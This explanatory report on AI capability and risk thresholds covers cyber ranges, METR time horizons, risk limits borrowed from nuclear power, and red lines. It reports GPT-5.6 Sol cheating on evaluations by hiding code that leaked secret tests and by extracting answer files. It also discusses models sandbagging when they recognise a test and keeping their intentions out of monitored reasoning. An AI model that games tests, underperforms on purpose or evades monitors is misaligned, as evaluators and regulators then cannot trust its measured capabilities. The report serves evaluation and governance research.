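A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a tester attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

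Three complete takeovers are strong evidence of a capability, though a narrower one than many thresholds describe. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns "hardened" systems, so a perfect score on this range would not show that a model had reached that threshold.

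Mythos Preview also failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control technology. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial systems. Its performance was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's caution soon proved justified. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in training) completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the improvement on either range alone. Whether the newer checkpoint was better or the first ten attempts at Cooling Tower were unlucky, a verdict based on the earlier failure would have been overturned within weeks,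 without a new model release.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts different tasks on one scale by asking how long each would take a skilled person. METR fits a curve to a model's results, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. A law that set a threshold at "a time horizon of four hours" without naming a success rate could refer to either the 50% or the 80% horizon, which for this model differ by a factor of four.

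The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that, inside AI companies, models can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. Estimates on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's own engineers already know the code. But a regulator worried about automated AI research would also want to know how models perform on messy tasks.

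The human times are also uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed in the same analysis, which helps forecasters but is little help to anyone enforcing a fixed threshold.

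METR also removed 15 of its test tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily cheat. With the new set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR was right to fix the tasks, but a company whose model crossed a legal threshold because of such a revision would have grounds to complain.

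### When the tests run out

A test set is saturated when the best models pass nearly everything in it, so it can no longer measure how good they are. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. By May, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

AISI had the same problem with its narrower cyber tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the limit success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend but bad for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because an attacker can buy more tokens.

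In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these leave more room for scores to rise, but people have to grade them, and graders may disagree about what is useful.

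### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon of 24 hours or more. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

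| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Position under the invented law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Above |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, since the model did not do the task. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids guessing, but it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes seems absurd for a threshold about research ability, but less so for one about hacking, where breaking into the test is itself some evidence of the skill.

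Even if everyone agreed on METR's standard method, it would be uncertain whether a system had crossed the 24-hour threshold. The interval of 5 to 40 hours includes 24, and if the human times were off by a factor of 2.3, an estimate of 11.3 hours could become 26. METR also considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, so a legislature that chose this threshold would be setting a value that nobody could reliably check.

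METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is sensible as expert judgement, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and a court might find that judgement hard to review.

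The result for an earlier model was much less ambiguous. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is so far below 24 hours that no plausible correction would bring the model close. The tests work fairly well for models far below a threshold, but get worse as a model approaches it.

### Models that recognise a test

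Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test can also underperform on purpose, for example because a high score would delay its release. If it does, even 300 failures in a row are weak evidence of what it could do elsewhere.

Evaluators look for strategic underperformance by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. But the review fails if a model learns to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, and the checklist depends on the developer's knowledge and honesty.

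METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the evaluation itself. It found the model's open misbehaviour mildly reassuring, since OpenAI had caught and reported it. A later model that behaved much better might worry METR more, because it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle whether a model has done so, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

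### When evaluators differ

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress, and in August 2026 the company reported that it did not believe its models had reached it, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development). METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data. It concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

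METR's main published measurement, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, just below 2, with an interval extending well to both sides, from 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because METR's covers October rather than August and includes unreleased models. An earlier Anthropic report had given 1.7 times, and Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to those newer models. The cause of the acceleration is less clear. METR attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites two economists who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Anthropic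 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

Smaller differences arise even when evaluators use the same tasks. When METR moved to different testing software, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Much of this was probably noise, but Sonnet 4.5 would have crossed a 150-minute threshold only with the new software.

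Better reporting would let readers see where these disagreements come from, though it would not remove them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, addresses some common omissions. Developers have claimed scores "above human average" without specifying which humans, and some have published results only for models with safeguards already in place. The Centre for the Governance of AI's October 2026 proposal that providers report uplift in a standard format would also help. Sol's case suggests that developers should also have to publish the result under each reasonable way of scoring, since a company could have published only the 11.3-hour figure without lying.

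### Margins below a threshold

A safety margin is a lower value at which a developer starts to prepare, so that a model doesn't cross the real threshold between two tests. Its size depends on how fast capabilities grow and how long preparation takes. Suppose the threshold is again a 24-hour horizon, the developer tests every six months, and safeguards take another three months to build. AISI estimates that horizons on METR's tasks (at 80% reliability) double about every 4.2 months. At that rate they grow 4.4-fold in nine months, so the developer should start preparing when the horizon reaches 24 / 4.4, or about 5.5 hours.

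This calculation allows for growth but not for measurement error. Dividing again by 2.3, to allow for possible errors in the human times, lowers the starting point to about 2.4 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max exceeded that in 2025, so a margin wide enough to cover the known uncertainties would have triggered preparations for a model that METR considered a low-risk, incremental improvement.

The growth rate is uncertain too. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons on its own cyber tasks doubled every eight months, and by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. Covering the same nine months requires a 2.2-fold margin under the first estimate and a 3.8-fold margin under the second. Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 to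 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a fourfold margin below a 30-minute threshold would give far less warning than it appears to.

### What to do with doubt

When tests are weak, a developer can set the threshold early and treat a model as having crossed it unless the tests rule that out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The harm from a missed danger may be irreversible, while a false alarm mostly means delay. The rule also gives developers a reason to pay for tests that reduce uncertainty, which they would not have if doubt counted in their favour. For example, when METR added long tasks to its test set, the upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central value to 2.3 times.

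The opposite response is to keep legal duties away from tests this weak. A penalty is hard to defend if it depends on how an evaluator scores cheating, or on human completion times that nobody measured. If doubt counts as a crossing, nearly every leading model may soon be classified as over the threshold, and the classification will no longer distinguish between them. CCIA and ITIF asked South Korea to judge systems by what they can do instead of by training compute. That would have tied the law to measurements like these, which are much easier to dispute than a count of operations.

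The first response is more convincing for light duties. A regulator could treat a threshold as crossed whenever the upper end of a model's interval is above it, and require only notification and further testing. Under the invented 24-hour law, this rule would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The rule would miss a model that had deliberately failed the tests, because an interval reflects only the runs that the evaluator saw.

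A ban on release needs firmer evidence, or at least a stated reason for acting without it. Further testing may not supply that evidence, because a model can become too capable for the tests to measure before evaluators agree on the last result. Someone then has to decide how much risk to accept without knowing whether the model has the capability.

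## Risk thresholds and red lines

A regulator that sets a risk threshold decides, before it sees a product, how much risk to accept. It specifies a harm and the highest probability of that harm it will tolerate over a given period. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and factories have used such limits for decades. A red line instead rules out a capability or behaviour regardless of the safeguards in place.

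### Figures from nuclear power and aviation

American limits allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours for aircraft and one reactor failure per 10,000 reactor-years for nuclear power. The aircraft number is 100,000 times lower, but it is per hour rather than per year. At exactly these rates, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year and a country with 100 reactors would each average one failure a century. Behrens and Özcan give a stricter American figure of one in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactivity.

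*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the choice of event matters as much as the period. Suppose a chatbot pushes a user towards self-harm in one conversation in 10 million. The probability per conversation is very low, but with a billion conversations a year, this would happen about 100 times a year. A company and its regulator could both state the risk correctly and still disagree about whether it is high.

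A threshold also has to specify which paths to harm it covers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give the example of American rocket launches, which used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. An AI developer that applied one fixed limit to each type of attack would accept more total risk the more types it distinguished.

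The American nuclear figures are less binding than they look. Under the safety goals of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face, with a similar goal for cancer. The NRC notes that the policy statement setting out these goals "was not a regulation", though it influenced later rules. The commissioners also insisted that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, and declined to make preventing severe core damage a separate goal. Behrens and Özcan therefore seem to overstate the figure of one in 10,000 when they describe it as something operators must demonstrate.

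### The three bands

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses two risk thresholds. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper threshold is 1 in 1,000. Between the thresholds, whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

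Suppose each of 20 workers near a machine has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed by it in a year, and a guard that lasts 20 years would halve that risk. Over its life, the guard would prevent 0.01 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £20,000. The employer must buy it at £15,000 and probably also at £40,000, since a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, but can refuse at £1 million.

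According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, the three bands date from a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE later consulted the public on using them more widely and received over 150 responses, mostly favourable. The nuclear document, still published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, cautions that different industries need not have the same limits. Some practitioners, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise how companies use the figures.

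One advantage of the middle band for frontier AI would be that developers have to keep adding safeguards while the cost is reasonable, whereas a developer whose model passes a single threshold has no further reason to add them. But someone must judge what is reasonable, and in British nuclear power the regulator does this plant by plant. Koessler and her co-authors report complaints that ALARP is vague and stifles innovation. A developer judging its own case could easily exploit the vagueness.

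### Two ways to use a risk threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish direct from indirect use of risk thresholds. In direct use, a developer estimates a model's risk before a major decision such as release, compares the estimate with the threshold, and adds safeguards until the risk is low enough. This is the usual practice in other industries.

In indirect use, the risk threshold helps to set capability thresholds. The regulator or developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how a capability could lead to harm. From this it works out the capability level at which the risk would be too high, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. The developer then tests each model for the capability and does not need to estimate the risk again each time.

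For now, they recommend relying mainly on the indirect use, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. In either use, the risk threshold should inform the decision without determining it. For example, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold might have to notify its board or run more tests.

The indirect route still depends on a risk estimate, since nobody can say which capability is too dangerous without one. But people can make the estimate well before a launch and publish it for others to criticise. That is a good reason to prefer this route, as long as someone revises the estimate when attackers or defences change.

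Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units, so a developer can notice if it is being ten times stricter about biology than about hacking. They leave developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards. But a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to underestimate its risk. The paper suggests splitting the estimate among separate assessors, who might each cover one stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it. This makes manipulation harder, but small biases still multiply. If five assessors each underestimate the probability of their stage by 20%, the combined estimate is about two-thirds too low.

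### A worked example

Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. Without the model, people make 50 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the probability of an attack is about 5 in 10,000 a year. The model can then multiply each attempt's chance of success by at most 1.2. A model that multiplies it by 1.1 adds 0.5 in 10,000 and passes, while one that doubles it adds 5 in 10,000 and fails.

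The verdict depends just as much on the number of attempts:

| Attempts a year | Added by a 1.1x model | Added by a 2x model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 in 10,000 (passes) | 0.5 in 10,000 (passes) |
| 50 | 0.5 in 10,000 (passes) | 5 in 10,000 (fails) |
| 500 | 5 in 10,000 (fails) | 50 in 10,000 (fails) |

Uplift trials can measure the multiplier, although the interval from the Boston trial of novices, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both 1.1 and 2. No experiment can measure how many people attempt mass murder in secret, or how often an attempt with a 1 in 100,000 chance succeeds. Historical data is also of little help, because fifty years without a success would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly probability of up to about 6%, 120 times the figure in the example.

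The model might also encourage more people to try. If it doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, it would add 15 in 10,000 instead of 5, and a trial that measured only the chance of success would miss most of the increase. Neither governments nor companies can make the estimate well alone, because governments know more about attackers and companies know more about models.

The limit in the example applies to each model separately. If ten developers each released a model that added 0.5 in 10,000 to the risk, each model would be within the limit, but together they would add 5 in 10,000.

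### Choosing the number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung find three main ways in which regulators have justified a limit: the risks people accept in daily life, the limits of other industries, and cost-benefit analysis. The OECD later surveyed experts on these and a fourth, expert opinion. The experts were neutral on using daily-life risks and mildly favoured the other three.

The risks people accept in daily life are a poor guide to what risks to accept from AI. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have had no say. A risk that is tiny for one person can also be large in total. If accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the NRC's 0.1% goal allows a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million for someone living near a reactor. Applied to all 8 billion people on Earth, that would allow 4,000 expected deaths a year.

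Limits in other industries at least come from public decisions, but they vary enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the paper cites a British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for transporting dangerous substances. The equivalent Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. The worked example uses the British figure. Under the Swiss one, the risk from even the 1.1x model would be 50,000 times too high. A regulator who borrows a limit still has to explain why AI is more like one industry than another. The NRC could compare nuclear power with coal, since both generate electricity, but AI has no such obvious alternative.

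Cost-benefit analysis weighs a risk against what society gets in return. The maritime industry estimated how much benefit should justify one expected death, using aviation revenues as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific advances. Cost-benefit analysis also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. If a model brings $10 billion in benefits and a life is valued at $10 million, the method would justify up to 1,000 expected deaths. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes the risk usually gets the benefit.

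Experts can help estimate probabilities, but their expertise does not settle how much risk other people should bear. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends cost-benefit analysis together with explicit steps to find out what concerns the public and why. This approach seems right for AI too. Thresholds from other industries can suggest a range, and analysis can show the downsides of each option, but a public body then has to choose the threshold.

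According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency published draft safety goals for comment in February 1982, began a two-year evaluation in 1983 and issued the final policy in August 1986. AI developers release several generations of models in four and a half years, so an AI regulator would probably need a provisional numerical threshold while it settled on a final one.

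### Proposals for AI

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Deepika Raman and colleagues at Berkeley, calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. It recommends setting them where a model substantially increases risk, before the increase becomes severe. For open-weight models, it suggests a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. When a trial gives a range of estimates, a developer could compare either the average or the upper end with the threshold. If the range includes the threshold, the developer should test more people.

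The proposal covers eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and economic disruption, which most company policies leave out. Despite its title, most of its recommendations are not risk thresholds. For weapons, the model must not be "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. The sample wording for thresholds on misinformation and self-improvement uses the placeholders x, y and z instead of actual percentages. One economic threshold is crossed when large groups of people become impoverished with no means to subsist, a disaster to prevent that a developer cannot test for before release.

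*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and proposes sorting models into tiers by the probability and severity of harm. In its example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Where nobody can estimate the probabilities, developers would use scenarios instead, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones. If scenarios don't work either, they would use capabilities. Each tier would have a safety margin, wider where measurement is worse or the tier is more dangerous.

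Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to attach safeguards to a tier. A regulator could prescribe the safeguards, or it could give the developer a risk budget and let it choose them. Their arbitrary example is a safeguard that cuts dangerous assistance by 10% and costs $500,000. A developer would need 16 of these, costing $8 million, to bring the 2x model in the worked example under its limit. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but one way of tricking a model could defeat several at once. Until developers can measure how safeguards work in combination, prescribing the most important ones is safer. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that protection against theft may be worth requiring at any cost.

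The International Center for Future Generations puts more emphasis on the burden of proof. Its researchers Behrens and Özcan call AI companies' self-governance an "inversion" of normal oversight, since companies in other high-risk industries must prove that they meet a government's limits. Their study proposes no numerical limit for AI. Their main demand is that both the condition to test for and the action that follows be fully defined, a requirement that few of the Berkeley thresholds would meet.

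Researchers in quantitative risk modelling are trying to estimate the missing probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a danger into scenarios and estimates how often someone attempts each one, how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much harm it would do. For example, if criminals attack 1,000 companies a year, 2% of attacks succeed and each success costs $5 million, annual losses are $100 million. If AI raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, losses triple to $300 million.

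The methodology's example is cyberattacks, where actual losses can be used to check the model. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses don't change, the modellers know to review it. Caputo and colleagues likewise expect numbers to work best in cybersecurity, because minor attacks on weak systems will probably come before major ones. Biological attacks are too rare for this kind of check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) expresses the hope that such models will estimate the probability of exceeding a given amount of harm within a given time, which a regulator would need to enforce a risk threshold.

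*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies between 8% and 35% overall. One company received 4% for how it sets its risk tolerance, partly because it ruled out "severe harm" without defining the term. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers measure added risk against different baselines, so two companies that adopted the same limit could be accepting different amounts of risk.

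### From thresholds to red lines

The thresholds in both the Berkeley and Oxford proposals work much like red lines when safeguards are unreliable. Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should be set without regard to safeguards, because attackers can get around nearly any safeguard. Caputo and colleagues accept that a very capable model might be unacceptable whatever safeguards its developer adds.

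The best-known list of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. In March 2024, participants in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed five:

- No AI system should have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to it and take part.
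- No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

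More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, released on 22 September 2025 as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with robust enforcement. The call leaves the choice of lines to governments, though its organisers suggested some, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

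Two days later, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The General Assembly had created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance that August, but neither can impose limits. The EU bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but no capabilities. No government appears to have adopted the Beijing list as law, and the agreement that the Global Call wanted by the end of 2026 does not seem close.

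### Objections to red lines

The Beijing lines are vague enough that reasonable people could disagree about when a system gains influence "unduly" or when losses become serious. Supporters can reply that diplomats often agree on a principle first and work out the details later. Raman and colleagues offer a good test of whether the details are sufficient: different evaluators with the same access should reach the same verdict. The cyber line would come closer to passing if it named a sum of money and a type of target.

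Verification is a harder problem. Inspectors would have to find secret training runs, and a model that crossed the fifth line could hide that it had crossed the others. One reply is that a ban can be useful without inspections, since hardly any government openly defends biological weapons even though the Biological Weapons Convention has never had an inspection system. But a red line without verification may affect what developers admit to more than what they build. The Soviet Union signed the convention and still secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

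A ban on a capability also removes its benefits. A model that can find flaws in software can help repair them, so a strict cyber line would also deprive defenders of that help. Raman and colleagues think no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but they would let the line depend on how fast society can defend itself. Software companies can distribute a fix much faster than health authorities can develop and deliver a vaccine, so the line for biology should come earlier.

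Some critics think models are already too close to the red lines for a ban to be realistic. Raman and colleagues would address this by placing the working threshold well before the red line, several levels earlier in the case of self-replication. This helps only if developers stop at the earlier threshold.

By late 2026, models had probably crossed the cyber line as the scientists wrote it, which concerns what a system can do. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without a person guiding each step. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test. A system that can take over well-defended computers can very likely do expensive damage, though one could argue that neither case proves the ability to cause "serious" losses.

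The evidence on self-improvement is weaker. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement. However, the red line only rules out systems that can improve themselves without human approval and help, and neither report shows that a model could do this. A company could automate nearly all of its research without crossing the line, as long as someone approved each step, even if that person no longer understood what they were approving.

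OpenAI released Astra after strengthening its safeguards. A capability threshold allows this, whereas a red line would have ruled out release regardless of the safeguards.

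## Who sets the line, who checks it and what follows a crossing

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI itself set the risk threshold, decided that the model had crossed it, and judged its own safeguards good enough. Other arrangements would give some of these decisions to a regulator, a panel or an outside evaluator.

### Who could set a threshold

Developers know their models best and can change a threshold quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas the European Commission has not changed its figure of 10^25 FLOP since the AI Act became law in 2024. But a company can loosen a threshold as quickly as it can tighten one, and it bears the cost of every delay a strict threshold causes. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected at a Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests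 and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

A government has a better claim than a company to decide how much danger other people should bear, because those people can vote it out. In a survey cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models, though a regulator can't infer from that what test result should count as too dangerous. Governments are also slower than companies, usually know less about the models, and have interests of their own. France and Germany, for example, wanted a higher compute threshold partly to ease the burden on local firms.

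Under the EU's Code of Practice, the law imposes the duty and providers set their own risk tiers. How much this constrains a developer depends on what the rules specify. A regulator could forbid any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of completing a named laboratory task, and leave developers to show that theirs does not. The Code specifies much less. Martino Lena points out that even where providers are asked to justify their criteria, they have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

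The OECD's experts preferred a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. The EU has a panel of independent experts, but it cannot set thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert lets the Commission demand documents from the provider. A panel with power over thresholds would combine more kinds of knowledge than a company or ministry has, but its members would have to agree, and many of the best-informed candidates have worked for developers.

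Different bodies can make different decisions. Developers and panels are well placed to propose a metric and a test for it. A government has a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, even if it takes longer, because that is not a technical question.

### Whether consultations change the text

It is hard to show that a comment changed a rule, because many people usually ask for the same thing and officials also take advice in private. The AI Act is one of the better-documented cases. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use, with strict rules for screening job applicants and lighter ones for filtering spam. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and others warned in the consultation that August that the draft did not address general-purpose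 AI. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council suggested that such systems might need separate treatment. The final law has a set of rules for them, including the compute threshold.

These dates support the claim that commenters noticed the gap early, but not that their comments led to it being filled. Uuk himself writes that ChatGPT made the gap politically impossible to ignore, and the European Parliament proposed its tiered rules for foundation models in June 2023, after ChatGPT's release. His organisation was one of the commenters, so it has an interest in promoting this version of events.

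The evidence from other consultations is mixed on whether comments influence the final rules. The Commission's final guidelines gave AFME's banks most of what they had requested on fine-tuning, though the Commission had also consulted member states and its own pool of experts. Two days after comments closed, South Korea's ministry announced that it would keep its decree largely as drafted, so it had little time to weigh the last comments.

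Commenters' influence on the drafting of the Code of Practice is harder to trace. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained sharper reporting commitments instead of key performance indicators, which measure how well a provider keeps a commitment, and warned stakeholders not to expect any indicators in the final version. That was a significant change for anyone who wanted to compare providers, but outsiders can't tell whether commenters had asked for it because the AI Office kept survey answers confidential.

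Access to the discussions was also uneven. The AI Office gave applicants nine days, from 12 to 21 June 2026, to apply for a workshop on outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Applicants needed a record of high-quality model evaluations or influential work on AI governance. Those criteria are sensible for technical advice, but they exclude nearly everyone who would bear the risk. In the signatory taskforce, the AI Office and the companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it.

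### What each kind of checker can see

A developer's own staff may be able to see everything. The Code requires providers to assign four responsibilities for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) lists them as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance staff can challenge a release, but they work for the company that wants to release the model.

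Self-assessment also involves choices that outsiders rarely notice. Martino Lena describes how OpenAI, when testing Astra's capabilities, counted a refusal of a dangerous request as a success because it assumed the model could have complied. This was a cautious choice, since a developer that counted refusals as failures would report a less capable model.

External evaluators hired by the provider are more independent, but they see only what their contract allows. At the workshop on 15 July, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring them on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop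 and suggested clarifications to the scoring and criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office responded in a report published on 21 October, but said its views could change. The proposal is therefore not yet an accreditation scheme, which the OECD's experts most wanted.

It is hard for evaluators to be financially independent when the company they are checking pays them. California adopted two laws on evaluators in September 2026. SB 813 establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on the bills, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when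 sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggested that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

A pool would end direct payment by developers, but evaluators would still depend on them for access, and a developer could shut out an evaluator it disliked. As a partial remedy, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter asking developers to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. A developer that shut out one group would then have to explain why it had kept the others.

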